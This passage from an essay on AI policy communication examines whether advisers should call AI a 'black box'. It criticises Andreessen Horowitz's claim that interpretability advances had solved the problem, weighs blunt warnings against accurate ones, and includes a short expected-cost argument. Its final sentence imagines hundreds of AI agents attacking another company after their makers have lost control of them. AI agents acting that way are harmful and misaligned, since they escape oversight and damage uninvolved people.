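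The more accurate description still supports requirements to test, keep logs and monitor models after release, because developers will not foresee every failure. Supporters of strict liability can also use it to argue that a company that profits from an unpredictable product should pay for unexpected harm. Opponents of liability keep the development-risk defence, but they cannot use unpredictability as a general excuse, because developers can measure many kinds of harm in advance.

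### The claim that the problem was solved

In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm that invests in AI, made the opposite error in a letter to President Biden and repeated it in evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models. The firm wrote that advocates of safety guidelines often mention the "black box" nature of AI models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It added that this ensured the integrity of open-source models.

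The claim leaves almost all of the seven questions unanswered. Andreessen Horowitz did not name an advance, a model or a test, so no legislator could have checked it. Only the decision at stake is fairly clear, because the firm's *written evidence on Large Language Models* also warned that "Overbearing regulations risk ceding western leadership to China", and there is less reason to regulate if the problem is solved.

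The best-known advance that autumn was much more modest. In October 2023 Anthropic reported that sparse autoencoders could pick out interpretable features in a one-layer language model, which is far smaller than any commercial system. An adviser could have described this accurately, without giving the firm an argument against rules, by writing, "Researchers have started to find recognisable concepts inside very small models, and do not yet know whether the method works on large ones."

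Interpretability researchers objected. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, said, "Almost any researcher in machine learning should have known that this statement was false." According to the If Anyone Builds It page, Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim at a Senate forum, later acknowledged under pressure that it was untrue. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the statement, said he "hadn't proofread" it and called the claim "clearly incorrect". As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, nobody has told either government that the claim was false. They campaign for a ban, so they have a strong motive to publicise the episode, but Carmack's admission is quoted directly.

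Nanda does not think that models are inscrutable either. In *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he told Robert Wiblin that neural networks are "only kind of a black box" and that probes are a boring technique that works. He also said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and that he saw no realistic way to get the robust guarantees some people want. His team has since changed its goals to match, moving from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to safety problems on which it can test its progress, as he explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

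Casper thought researchers deserved some of the blame. He wrote that Anthropic's promotion of its own results seemed to have led to the firm's claim. People who replied to him objected that Anthropic had been clear about the limits of its work, and one accused the firm of simply lying to governments. The paper Casper was reviewing came out in May 2024, after a letter written in 2023, so only earlier publicity could have misled the firm, and he offered no evidence that it did. He answered more convincingly that researchers could "write defensively" to make their words harder for hostile readers to misuse, though he admitted that this might take more effort than it is worth. It probably is worth the effort for an adviser, whose readers will seldom open the original paper.

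### Do warnings have to be blunt?

A minister may have only thirty seconds for a warning, which is too little time for seven answers. Many people also assume that programmers understand the software they build, so telling them that nobody understands how AI works may leave them closer to the truth, even if it is an overstatement. *Most People Don’t Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, a LessWrong post from December 2023, makes the blunt claim and in the next sentence lists what researchers do understand, including the dynamics of training and the design of the networks.

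Some writers overstate on purpose. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, another post on the forum, says it makes overly strong claims so that readers will dispute particular points, and defends using memes because safety ideas are "boring and anti-memetic". Overstatement can work on a forum where well-informed people reply within hours, but it is less suited to a committee room, where the person most likely to object is a lobbyist.

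Defenders of blunt language can also point to unequal costs. Suppose that missing a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as imposing a needless restriction. Restricting AI is then worthwhile if

p × 99 > (1 − p) × 1

where p is the probability of catastrophe, and this holds whenever p is above 1%. A small chance is therefore enough to justify a serious precaution, and waiting for strong evidence would be a mistake.

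A cautious legislator may have reason to act on a low probability, but that doesn't give the adviser a reason to report a higher one. If the adviser thinks the risk is 0.2% and presents it as 5%, the legislator may impose a restriction that her own cautious standard would have rejected, because she can't tell that the adviser has already added caution to the estimate.

The argument from unequal harms also assumes that exaggerating ignorance always makes people more careful. "Nobody can know what AI will do" can be used to argue for a ban, but a company can use it equally well to claim it could not have foreseen an injury, and an industry group can use it to dismiss tests as meaningless. People who want developers to have more duties give their opponents an excuse when they repeat it.

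One counterexample is also enough to rebut an absolute warning. A lobbyist could describe Transluce's work on 9.9 and 9.11 in under a minute, and listeners might then doubt the sound parts of the warning too. Andreessen Horowitz wrote its own false sentence to rebut people who called AI a black box. But the firm would probably have opposed regulation whatever words they had used, so the episode does not show that blunt language hurt their case.

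Nobody seems to have measured how much credibility advisers lose when legislators catch them exaggerating. The Andreessen Horowitz case is discouraging, since experts rebutted the claim and the signatories may still have lost no credibility with the governments that received it. Exaggeration may well work for a while. Advisers have more reason to avoid it if they expect to testify again or if their opponents have experts of their own.

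A warning can be both short and accurate. "Nobody fully understands how AI works" is one word longer than the original, but it is not very informative, since the same is true of lithium. "Its makers can test it, but they cannot guarantee it" is more useful to a minister because it suggests testing requirements and leaves room for a ban. The adviser can keep the answers to the seven questions on a separate page for whoever has to defend the sentence.

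People have the least time for qualifications in an emergency, but the claims they need to make are also the simplest. An engineer who sees hundreds of agents attacking another company can truthfully say "we have lost control of them".
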